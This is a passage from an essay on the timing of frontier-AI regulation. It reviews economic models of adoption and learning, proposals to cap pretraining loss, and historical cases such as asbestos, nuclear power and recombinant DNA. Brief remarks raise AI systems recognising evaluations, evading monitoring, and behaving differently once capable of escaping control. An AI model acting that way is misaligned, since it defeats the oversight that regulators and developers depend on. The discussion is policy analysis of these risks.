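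Having an agency set the trigger would solve that problem, but danger would still be hard to measure. Tests before release are unreliable, and companies have a reason not to look for dangers that would lead to restrictions on their products. The trigger can also fire when AI is safe. In the example, each false alarm imposes a mandate costing 30. If this happens in more than about 26% of the cases where AI is safe, the false alarms cost more than the 6.3 that the automatic rule saved.

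The government also has to let the rule take effect when a model reaches the trigger. By then, hospitals and banks may rely on the model's predecessor, and the developer may be lobbying for an exemption. The legislature can suspend the rule, but only by voting to do so. Delay, which usually helps opponents of regulation, would therefore leave the rule in force.

### Learning by revising rules

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, would not delay binding rules. They consider the choice between a bad early rule and a late one false, because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. Legislators may make a similar mistake with AI, so Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want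 regulators to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule, adjust it repeatedly and improve how they learn.

Winter and Bullock are more worried that early rules will stick. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser partly agree, conceding that rules usually persist even when the evidence changes, because consensus is hard to win and institutions prefer stability. Revision can also follow political pressure instead of evidence. They report that the Trump administration pressed the EU to loosen its AI Act before it was fully in force.

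Gibson and Tang's idea of regulation as a staged investment can accommodate either approach. A disclosure law would be a small first investment, and a mandate would be an expansion made if the results justify it. The advantage over a general call for learning is that officials must say what the next step would cost and how likely the danger would have to be to justify it. But the method is only as good as those estimates, and it assumes that the government is free to expand or abandon regulation. Winter and Bullock's argument depends on a government that can tighten rules later, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's depends on one that can correct them, but better information does not by itself give a government either ability.

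### Objections and replies

Libertarian critics fear that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that the powers they propose are mostly for collecting information and hiring people, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. They left out broader emergency powers because they think a government could use those to entrench itself. They see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case of officials abusing such authority to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation.

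This example weakens their reply, because they name White House oversight as a safeguard but accused the executive branch of abuse in the dispute with Anthropic. In a later article, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise the powers will never be misused. Leaving out emergency powers also has a drawback, because an agency with excellent information and staff but no authority to stop a release still has to wait for a legislature to vote.

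Supporters of early mandates have the opposite worry, that a disclosure law will let politicians claim to have dealt with the problem. In the example, a duty that raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 does more harm than good if it also lowers the chance that the legislature acts from 100% to below 71%. New York's experience gives this fear some support. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint may justify clearer duties but does not explain the lower fines.

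Winter and Bullock answer that a ban or a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future, so supporters of stricter rules lose nothing by backing disclosure while they campaign for more. Events in California since the Hugging Face hack support this view. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Having a disclosure law evidently did not end the demand for stricter rules, but the law also did little to create that demand, because it did not require anyone to report the incident that changed people's minds.

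Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only a "negligible" burden on companies, but they provide few measurements. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never finished. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of those companies objected to the basic idea. SB 53 requires considerably more, including a channel for anonymous complaints with monthly updates to the employee who complained. Still, the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a $5 million compliance programme would take at most 1% of a covered large developer's revenue. The argument also doesn't need the burden to be negligible. The duty in the example would be worthwhile at any cost below 5.6, nearly a fifth of the cost of a mandate. Audits and protection against foreign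 spies would cost more, and the essay doesn't estimate the cost of either.

Winter and Bullock do least to answer the objection about when preparation should end. They would have governments regulate once it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed to prevent an intolerable risk, but Bullock accepts that people will disagree about when that point has come. In Pindyck's pollution model, the government stops waiting at a definite threshold, such as damage of $32 a ton. *Radical Optionality* sets no comparable threshold. After the hack, one supporter could cite the essay to call for a mandate, while another could cite it to treat the hack as a useful warning and ask for better reporting.

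Winter and Bullock warn that if governments begin to prepare only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A mandate that waits for unmistakable risks could also come too late, even with a well-staffed agency ready to enforce it. An if-then rule would make governments name the deciding evidence in advance, but on Winter and Bullock's own second assumption, they would have to choose it before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will be able to do.

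## Whether evidence comes from waiting or from use

All three views on timing depend on evidence arriving, as does the two-period example, in which everyone learns after one period whether AI is dangerous. Economists have begun to model where that evidence comes from. They disagree about whether society should slow AI down, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a technology's risks. Some assume learning by waiting, in which people find out about the risks as time passes, however widely the technology is used. Others assume learning by doing, in which people find out only by scaling the technology up or using it.

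When Rinehart and Thierer ask a government to wait, they mean delaying regulation while AI keeps spreading. In the economists' models, waiting means delaying the adoption of AI itself. Companies seldom hold back a profitable product voluntarily, so delaying adoption usually requires a rule that takes effect before most customers have switched. Someone who believes in learning by waiting therefore has a reason to regulate early, while someone who believes in learning by doing has a reason to let people use AI first and regulate afterwards.

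### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to AI. AI improves faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector using AI would like to switch back, but some cannot. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

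The model needs a few symbols:

- μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, given that none has come yet.
- λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. A rate of 0.05 a year means an average wait of 20 years.
- η is the chance that a sector using AI cannot switch back.
- Q₁ and Q₀ are a sector's yearly output with AI and with the old technology, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates.
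- D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Q₁.
- r is the discount rate, the rate at which later benefits count for less.

A planner acting for society should let a sector switch to AI when

Q₁ − Q₀ > μλη × [Q₀/(r − g₀) + (D − 1)Q₁/(r − g₁)]

The left side is this year's gain from using AI. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The brackets hold what a trapped sector loses over all later years: the old output it can no longer return to, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds what AI produces. (A further factor, for how well AI suits each sector, equals 1 in their calibration and drops out.)

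Beliefs change according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The equation does not include how many sectors use AI, so the planner learns just as fast when nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

Their most surprising result is that faster progress in AI can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. More capable AI does more damage if it goes wrong. And when the benefits grow nearly as fast as discounting shrinks them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of the total. Both effects depend on r − g₁, the discount rate minus the growth rate of AI output. With a discount rate of 4%, dividing by r − g₁ multiplies the permanent damage by about 71 if AI output grows at 2.6% a year, and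 by 500 if it grows at 3.8%.

For their calibration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also have lesser misuses in mind. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using AI cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI output grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Their formula gives this path:

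| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Share of sectors using AI, growth 2.6% | Share of sectors using AI, growth 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology gets started in about year 9 instead of year 18 because it overtakes the old one sooner. It falls behind later, when the fear of permanent damage matters more.

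These dates are sensitive to the discount rate. The multiplier is so large because the 3.8% growth rate is only just below the 4% discount rate. If the discount rate is 5%, full adoption takes about 36 years with slower growth and 32 with faster growth, so faster growth no longer delays adoption in the calibration. Faster growth is also a reason to adopt faster in any sector where the damage would be smaller than the output from AI, although any chance that the damage will turn out large lengthens the best delay again.

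The assumption about learning matters more than either of these. In the slower case, no sector uses AI for the first 18 years, yet the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to about 9%. If evidence came only from use, nobody would learn anything during those 18 years.

Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early if left alone. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using AI can correct this if the rate in each sector equals the expected damage that companies there ignore. A government that cannot set a separate rate for each sector can still improve matters by letting the less dangerous sectors use AI freely and barring the most dangerous ones until a set date. Either policy has to start at the beginning and loosen over time as planned.

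### Learning from use

The advice nearly reverses if people learn about harms only from real use. Under that assumption, Gans (2025) finds in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that there is generally a case for adopting AI faster, because harms then come to light sooner and society can react to them.

The model has two periods, and the second counts δ times as much as the first. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption. With probability μ, it is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so waiting without any adoption reveals nothing.

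Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, a government should allow AI only when μ is below b/d, or 0.25. Now suppose people learn from use and can abandon AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption brings b − μd in the first period on average, and a further b in the second if AI proves safe. It is worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b ≥ 0, that is, if μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

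At a 35% chance of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and to gain 0.585 in the second. The first-period loss is the price of finding out. (The draft of the paper, Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, has a sign error that would put this threshold at 0.61.)

If adoption is irreversible, whatever part of the economy adopts AI in the first period has to live with it in the second. Full adoption is then best only up to

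μ = b/[(1 + δ)d − δb] = 1/6.7 ≈ 0.15

Between 0.15 and about 0.29, the government should let part of the economy adopt AI, then expand adoption if no harm appears. Above about 0.29, it should allow no adoption.

Gans contrasts this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can find the harm without anyone adopting AI. Solving the model for both kinds, with a laboratory that never misses a harm, gives the best level of adoption in the first period:

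| How people learn | Can they abandon AI later? | Harm probability 0.20 | Harm probability 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

If adoption cannot be reversed and the probability of harm is 0.20, a government should allow 69% adoption if only use can reveal the harm and none if laboratory research can, even though the benefits, damage and odds are the same in both cases. Irreversibility is also less decisive than people on either side tend to suppose. At a harm probability of 0.27, it is a reason to limit adoption, but the need to learn from use is still a reason to allow some.

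However, the case for learning by doing weakens as the stakes rise. The reversible threshold is always less than twice the threshold without learning. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, a government that learns nothing should accept a probability of harm of at most 0.1%, and one that learns from fully reversible use should accept at most 0.19%. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe of that size has a 1% chance should reject first-period adoption under either assumption.

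Gans also assumes that the chance of spotting a harm rises in proportion to adoption, which overstates how much wide adoption reveals. If a chatbot harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 users should turn up about ten cases, and a further hundred million users would add little. Gans's policy advice is more modest than the model might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

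Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy based on such trials. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it with limited use in a sandbox. After the trial, the regulator approves the algorithm for public release or has it withdrawn. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers differ in how risky they believe their products are, and a regulator cannot see those beliefs. The trial works for harms that show up on a small scale, as many do, but it would not show what happens to schools once every student has a chatbot.

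### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period the company decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator. It also wants to scale up more than would be best for society, because it captures too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm.

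They recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as it learns. To set the cap, the regulator works out what scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. If it would choose 3 units this year and 6 next year provided nothing bad had turned up, the cap is 3 this year and either 6 or 3 next year, depending on the news. The company may choose any scale up to the cap without paying anything, but it may not exceed the cap, even if it offers to pay.

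Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator does not know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. So for each possible policy, they find the combination of knowledge and motives that leaves society worst off, then compare those worst outcomes.

The company might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and in that case no policy can beat having the regulator run the technology itself. No policy can therefore guarantee a better outcome than that, and the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse. If the company goes up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. It stops short only when it has learned something discouraging or wants to stay free to react if it does. Because the company is keener on scale than society is, any reason that makes it hold back is enough for society to want it to hold back too.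 Any other policy with this guarantee must also let the company reach the cap without a net penalty, which rules out a simple tax on scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem concerns commitment. A regulator needs commitment when its best plan includes a threat or promise that it will later be tempted to drop. A company that expects the regulator to give in can then change its behaviour to bring that about. With a speed limit, the cap at each moment is the one the regulator would choose given its current evidence, so it is never tempted to abandon the plan. They prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy has this property and also protects the regulator whatever the company knows or wants.

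The theorem assumes a regulator that wants what society wants and can reset the cap every period. It doesn't describe a legislature that needs a new majority for each change and hears from the companies before each vote. The guarantee also protects society only against surprises about the company. The regulator still sets the cap from its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong cap. Collingridge's objection to relying on a single set of probabilities applies here too.

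Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack. People learned from the hack too, and the harm it caused happened to be bearable.

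### What the cap would measure

In the model, the scale of a technology is a single number that everyone can see. For frontier AI, someone would have to choose the number, and two leading companies have begun to argue about it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well an AI model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better. Perplexity describes an AI model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text.

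*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

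This resembles an adaptive speed limit, since the cap stays in place until people have learned something and then moves. The timing would matter a good deal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to learn by waiting unless somebody imposes a limit.

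Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards a model for good results. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's post in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists a worse case from the same post. A limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), even though it also scores lower on the index (137 against 149).

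A cap on pretraining alone would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. SB 1047, which counted only the computing power used in training, had a similar gap.

Comparing companies is another problem, because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. This problem seems fixable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

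They worry more about cheating and about what happens when the limit ends. Someone could build an extremely capable model that gives the letter Z zero probability, which would make its perplexity infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Meanwhile, companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If the limit lapsed or a company broke it, models could catch up very quickly. People would then lose the chance to learn from each step before the next, which is part of the purpose of a speed limit.

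Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Even incomplete, the cap would slow one source of progress, and developers could extend it to other sources later. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. According to oaoage, Kaplan would also track several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That is probably closer to what a regulator would need, but it complicates the theory, because someone has to decide how much of one measure to trade for another, and the theorem about speed limits doesn't help with that decision.

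### Time helps only if someone uses it

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, uncertainty falls as time passes, without anyone doing any work. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody knows how productive that research is.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable, and safety research. Gan separates the danger into state hazard, which comes from operating the current AI model and builds up month by month, and step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger one, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing down without doing safety research therefore leaves step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard.

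Gan asks when a regulator can keep two promises: that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay within a ceiling, and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late and no rival will overtake. In his main scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes nearly three months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than about 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes.

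At 0.69 times the assumed productivity, Gan has a policy that keeps both promises. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its full-speed development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Whether any policy can keep both promises between 0.57 and 0.69 is unresolved.

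These figures rest on judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Larsen and Lifland. The group judges that full-speed development from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. It also judges that strict assessment of each company's risks would cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a year's pause and infers from it that each month of safety research, at the usual share of computing power, reduces all later danger by 8.3%.

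The result is therefore not evidence that a year's delay would help, because Gan assumed that it would. Starting from a risk lower than 75% would not change the two productivity thresholds. Gan sets the ceiling so that meeting it uses up the whole year of delay, so the ceiling would fall in proportion to the starting risk.

Gan is more useful on what could make a pause fail. The policy of learning first works because what researchers learn from today's models still helps protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models become more capable, research must be more productive than assumed for the policy to work. A later pause may then do better, particularly if stronger models also make safety research more productive. If both conditions hold, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start of the 18-month period to about month 9.

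Waiting too long is worse, though. In the basic scenario, pausing to allow more research at the usual rate stops being worthwhile after about month 16, because the model already in operation is so dangerous that running it during the pause does more harm than the research prevents. A regulator that wanted to pause at that point would also have to take the model out of use.

### Which assumption fits which risk

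Gans suggests asking whether the thing being studied behaves in a laboratory much as it will outside. If it does, as with most drugs and building materials, researchers can learn about it there. They learn much less when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI, for example, may discourage students at first by making their coursework easy to fake, and help them later by giving them a personal tutor. A trial lasting only a few months would not show both effects.

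Learning before release works best for dangerous knowledge. Testers can find out privately whether a model gives untrained people expert help with a pathogen, and it would be reckless to find out by letting the public use it. A rule that delays release until the tests are complete therefore produces evidence with little downside, but only if someone runs the tests and the tests work. Pachocki expects future models to get better at recognising evaluations, which would make this kind of evidence less reliable just as it becomes more important.

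Most of the evidence about AI's effects on education, jobs and public debate will come from use, so a long ban would mainly postpone it. Gans's model supports allowing these uses while people can still abandon them, and expanding them step by step where people cannot. But use does not automatically produce evidence, as the long history of leaded petrol shows. Learning from use requires independent people to measure the harm, which is one purpose of disclosure duties, and a comparison group that has not yet adopted the technology. A staggered introduction, with some school districts starting two years after others, would provide that group.

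Loss of control fits neither assumption well. Time alone will not reveal what an AI system that does not yet exist would do, so developers learn partly by building stronger ones. This is learning by doing, but it does not require public adoption, and each new system may be the one that causes the harm. Wider use of existing systems is a poor substitute, since a system that behaves well in a hundred million conversations may still behave differently when it is capable enough to escape. Of the four models, Gan's comes closest to this risk because it has separate effects for time, development and safety research. Slower development is then worthwhile to the extent that researchers can learn from the systems they already have.

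A single frontier model can pose all of these risks, so a regulator cannot apply one assumption to the whole technology. It can, however, set the order of a release: closed testing, then a limited trial that the company can end, then general access through the company's own servers, where it can still withdraw the model. Publishing the weights should come last because the company cannot withdraw the model after that, although later evidence can still improve the next one.

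## What early and late rules have cost in other fields

How early a government should regulate frontier AI depends partly on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late. Economists have to assume these amounts in their models, so both sides of the debate look for evidence in the history of older technologies. Supporters of early rules cite delays in regulating tobacco and fossil fuels, among other cases, while people who want to wait cite rules that failed to do what they were meant to or held back something useful.

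### Asbestos

Asbestos is probably the clearest example of a delayed mandate. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was harming workers. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a patient who had died of scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. An official survey in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it covered. Richard Doll tied heavy exposure to lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, even in people who had only lived near the mines.

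As early as 1931, Britain required asbestos factories to control their dust, but the rules did not cover most of the people who later handled the material in shipyards and on building sites. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos only in 1985, and white asbestos, the most common kind, in 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, but two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not ban white asbestos, the last kind still imported, until 2024.

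Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so people go on dying long after a ban. In 2001 the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* projected that past exposure would cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. It also cited a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved the Netherlands about €19 billion and reduced its projected 52,600 victims by 34,000, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay.

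In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, so a ban then would have been precautionary. It would still have come too late for about 18,600 people. A ban in 1931 would have rested on lung scarring alone, because nobody had yet established that asbestos caused cancer, but the scarring was deadly enough to justify much stronger rules than Britain adopted. As with leaded petrol, governments failed to act on early warnings.

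### The Audio Home Recording Act

Winter and Bullock give the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as an example of an early rule that missed its target. The Act responded to digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of an album, and perfect copies of those copies. Record companies feared losing sales, and manufacturers feared lawsuits because it was unclear whether taping music at home broke copyright law.

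According to the federal appeals court judgment in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.* (Edwards, 2020), the two industries struck a bargain in 1991 that Congress then enacted. Manufacturers would pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, nobody could sue them or their customers over non-commercial home copying.

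Digital tape never caught on with consumers, and music moved to computers. Royalties came to $517,581 in 1993, fell to $370,993 in 1996, and totalled about $13.2 million by the end of 2000 (Hull, 2002, *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*). A 1988 study had estimated the sales lost to home taping at 322.5 million recordings a year, worth about $3.2 billion at list prices. Eight years of royalties equalled about 0.4% of that estimated annual loss.

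The judgment shows that Congress knew about computers and left them out of the Act on purpose, whereas Winter and Bullock treat the Act as a failure to foresee the personal computer. The Act covers only devices sold primarily for copying music, and only recordings that contain nothing but sounds. Without these limits, the computer industry would have fought the bill. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act did not cover the player because it copied from hard drives. The court remarked that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". On similar grounds, the 2020 judgment excluded car stereos that copy CDs to a hard drive.

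Nobody in Congress could have predicted the MP3 player in detail, and better foresight might only have led the computer industry to bargain harder, much as critics of SB 1047 did over its thresholds.

The Act is still law, and Hull complained that Congress had written most of the royalty rates into the statute, where only an amendment could change them. Yet the mistake did little harm, because the Act covered so few products. Hull even thought the Act was reviving, since sales of home CD recorders had lifted royalties to $5.4 million in 2000. Lawsuits slowed innovation more than the Act did. Several companies held back their MP3 players while the Rio case was in court. Before the Act, when there was no clear rule, the threat of litigation had kept digital tape recorders out of most American shops until 1990.

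### Nuclear power

The most serious charge against early regulation concerns nuclear power. Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died from air pollution because regulatory barriers made nuclear energy too expensive. That is true only if regulation caused much of the expense, cheaper reactors could have replaced coal, and burning less coal saves lives.

American nuclear regulators had few accidents to judge the danger by, but safety and environmental requirements grew quickly in the 1970s, and again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

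The industry was in trouble before the accident, though. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second *Late Lessons* volume (2013), that by September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Expensive oil had drained the utilities' finances, inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and an economic slump had slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Utilities also cut back on coal plants, but they cut back more on reactors because reactors cost more to build. Regulation may still have contributed, since a rule that adds years to construction does the most damage when borrowing is expensive.

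Studies of nuclear construction costs also attribute the increase only partly to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, made up more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. Some of the extra supervision was itself a response to rules, however, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in 2016 that costs rose much less in France than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. France and South Korea also regulated their reactors, but they built the same designs repeatedly, so regulation alone does not explain the American increase.

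The evidence that coal kills is much stronger. Henneman and colleagues (2023) attributed about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal-fired power stations. If the reactors utilities never built had replaced half of that coal, and deaths had fallen in proportion, they would have prevented 230,000 deaths. Regulation would account for 115,000 of those deaths if it caused half of the shortfall in reactors, and about 58,000 if it caused a quarter. Earlier decades and other countries would add to these figures, so Winter and Bullock's number is possible, but it depends heavily on regulation's share of the blame, which nobody has established.

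Closures of working reactors give firmer evidence, because construction costs no longer matter. In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that Germany's closures after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants made up the lost output. Their estimate is evidence against shutting down safe reactors early, but weaker evidence about strict licensing of new ones.

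The United States partly reversed course in 1992, when Congress confirmed a simpler system in which one licence covers both building and operating a reactor. The first reactors completed under it, at Vogtle in Georgia, still finished about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget. By then American firms had lost much of their experience in building reactors, which a change in the law could not restore.

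### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the suspected danger. They agreed to this before anyone had been harmed and without knowing how likely harm was.

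In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories built for the deadliest germs (P4). The guidelines also required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines delayed researchers and cost them money. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to carry its materials to a British military laboratory with P4 facilities. Contamination ruined the attempt, and the team cloned rat insulin instead. Genentech, a young company, succeeded first by building the human gene chemically, a method that faced much lighter restrictions.

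NIH began to relax the guidelines in January 1979, less than three years after issuing them. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

The rules were guidelines, so the NIH director could amend them after public consultation. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 that would have written controls into law, but none passed. If one had, Congress might have had to vote again each time the controls were relaxed.

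NIH also had a standing body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, to review the rules and recommend changes. The committee met regularly whether or not there was a crisis, whereas a legislature usually returns to a subject only when forced to.

Most importantly, the guidelines allowed the research that could show whether they were necessary. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists reviewed the evidence on the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* and concluded that it was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Working under P4 conditions, NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The modified bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. In Gans's terms this was laboratory learning, and it worked because mice were a reasonable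 substitute for the outside world.

One weakness of the arrangement was that scientists who wanted looser rules had great influence over the committee that loosened them. The government added more members from outside science only in late 1978. The evidence happened to support the scientists, but a committee like this might also relax a rule that people needed. NIH also had unusual leverage because it could withdraw a laboratory's grant. The guidelines did not cover private companies, though many chose to follow them. An agency that issued similar guidelines for frontier AI would mostly address companies that do not depend on its money.

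### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say that cases like these are common and that regulators often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm.

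They accepted a case only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The list at the end of the chapter sorts the cases as follows:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
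| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated after the alarm | 11 |
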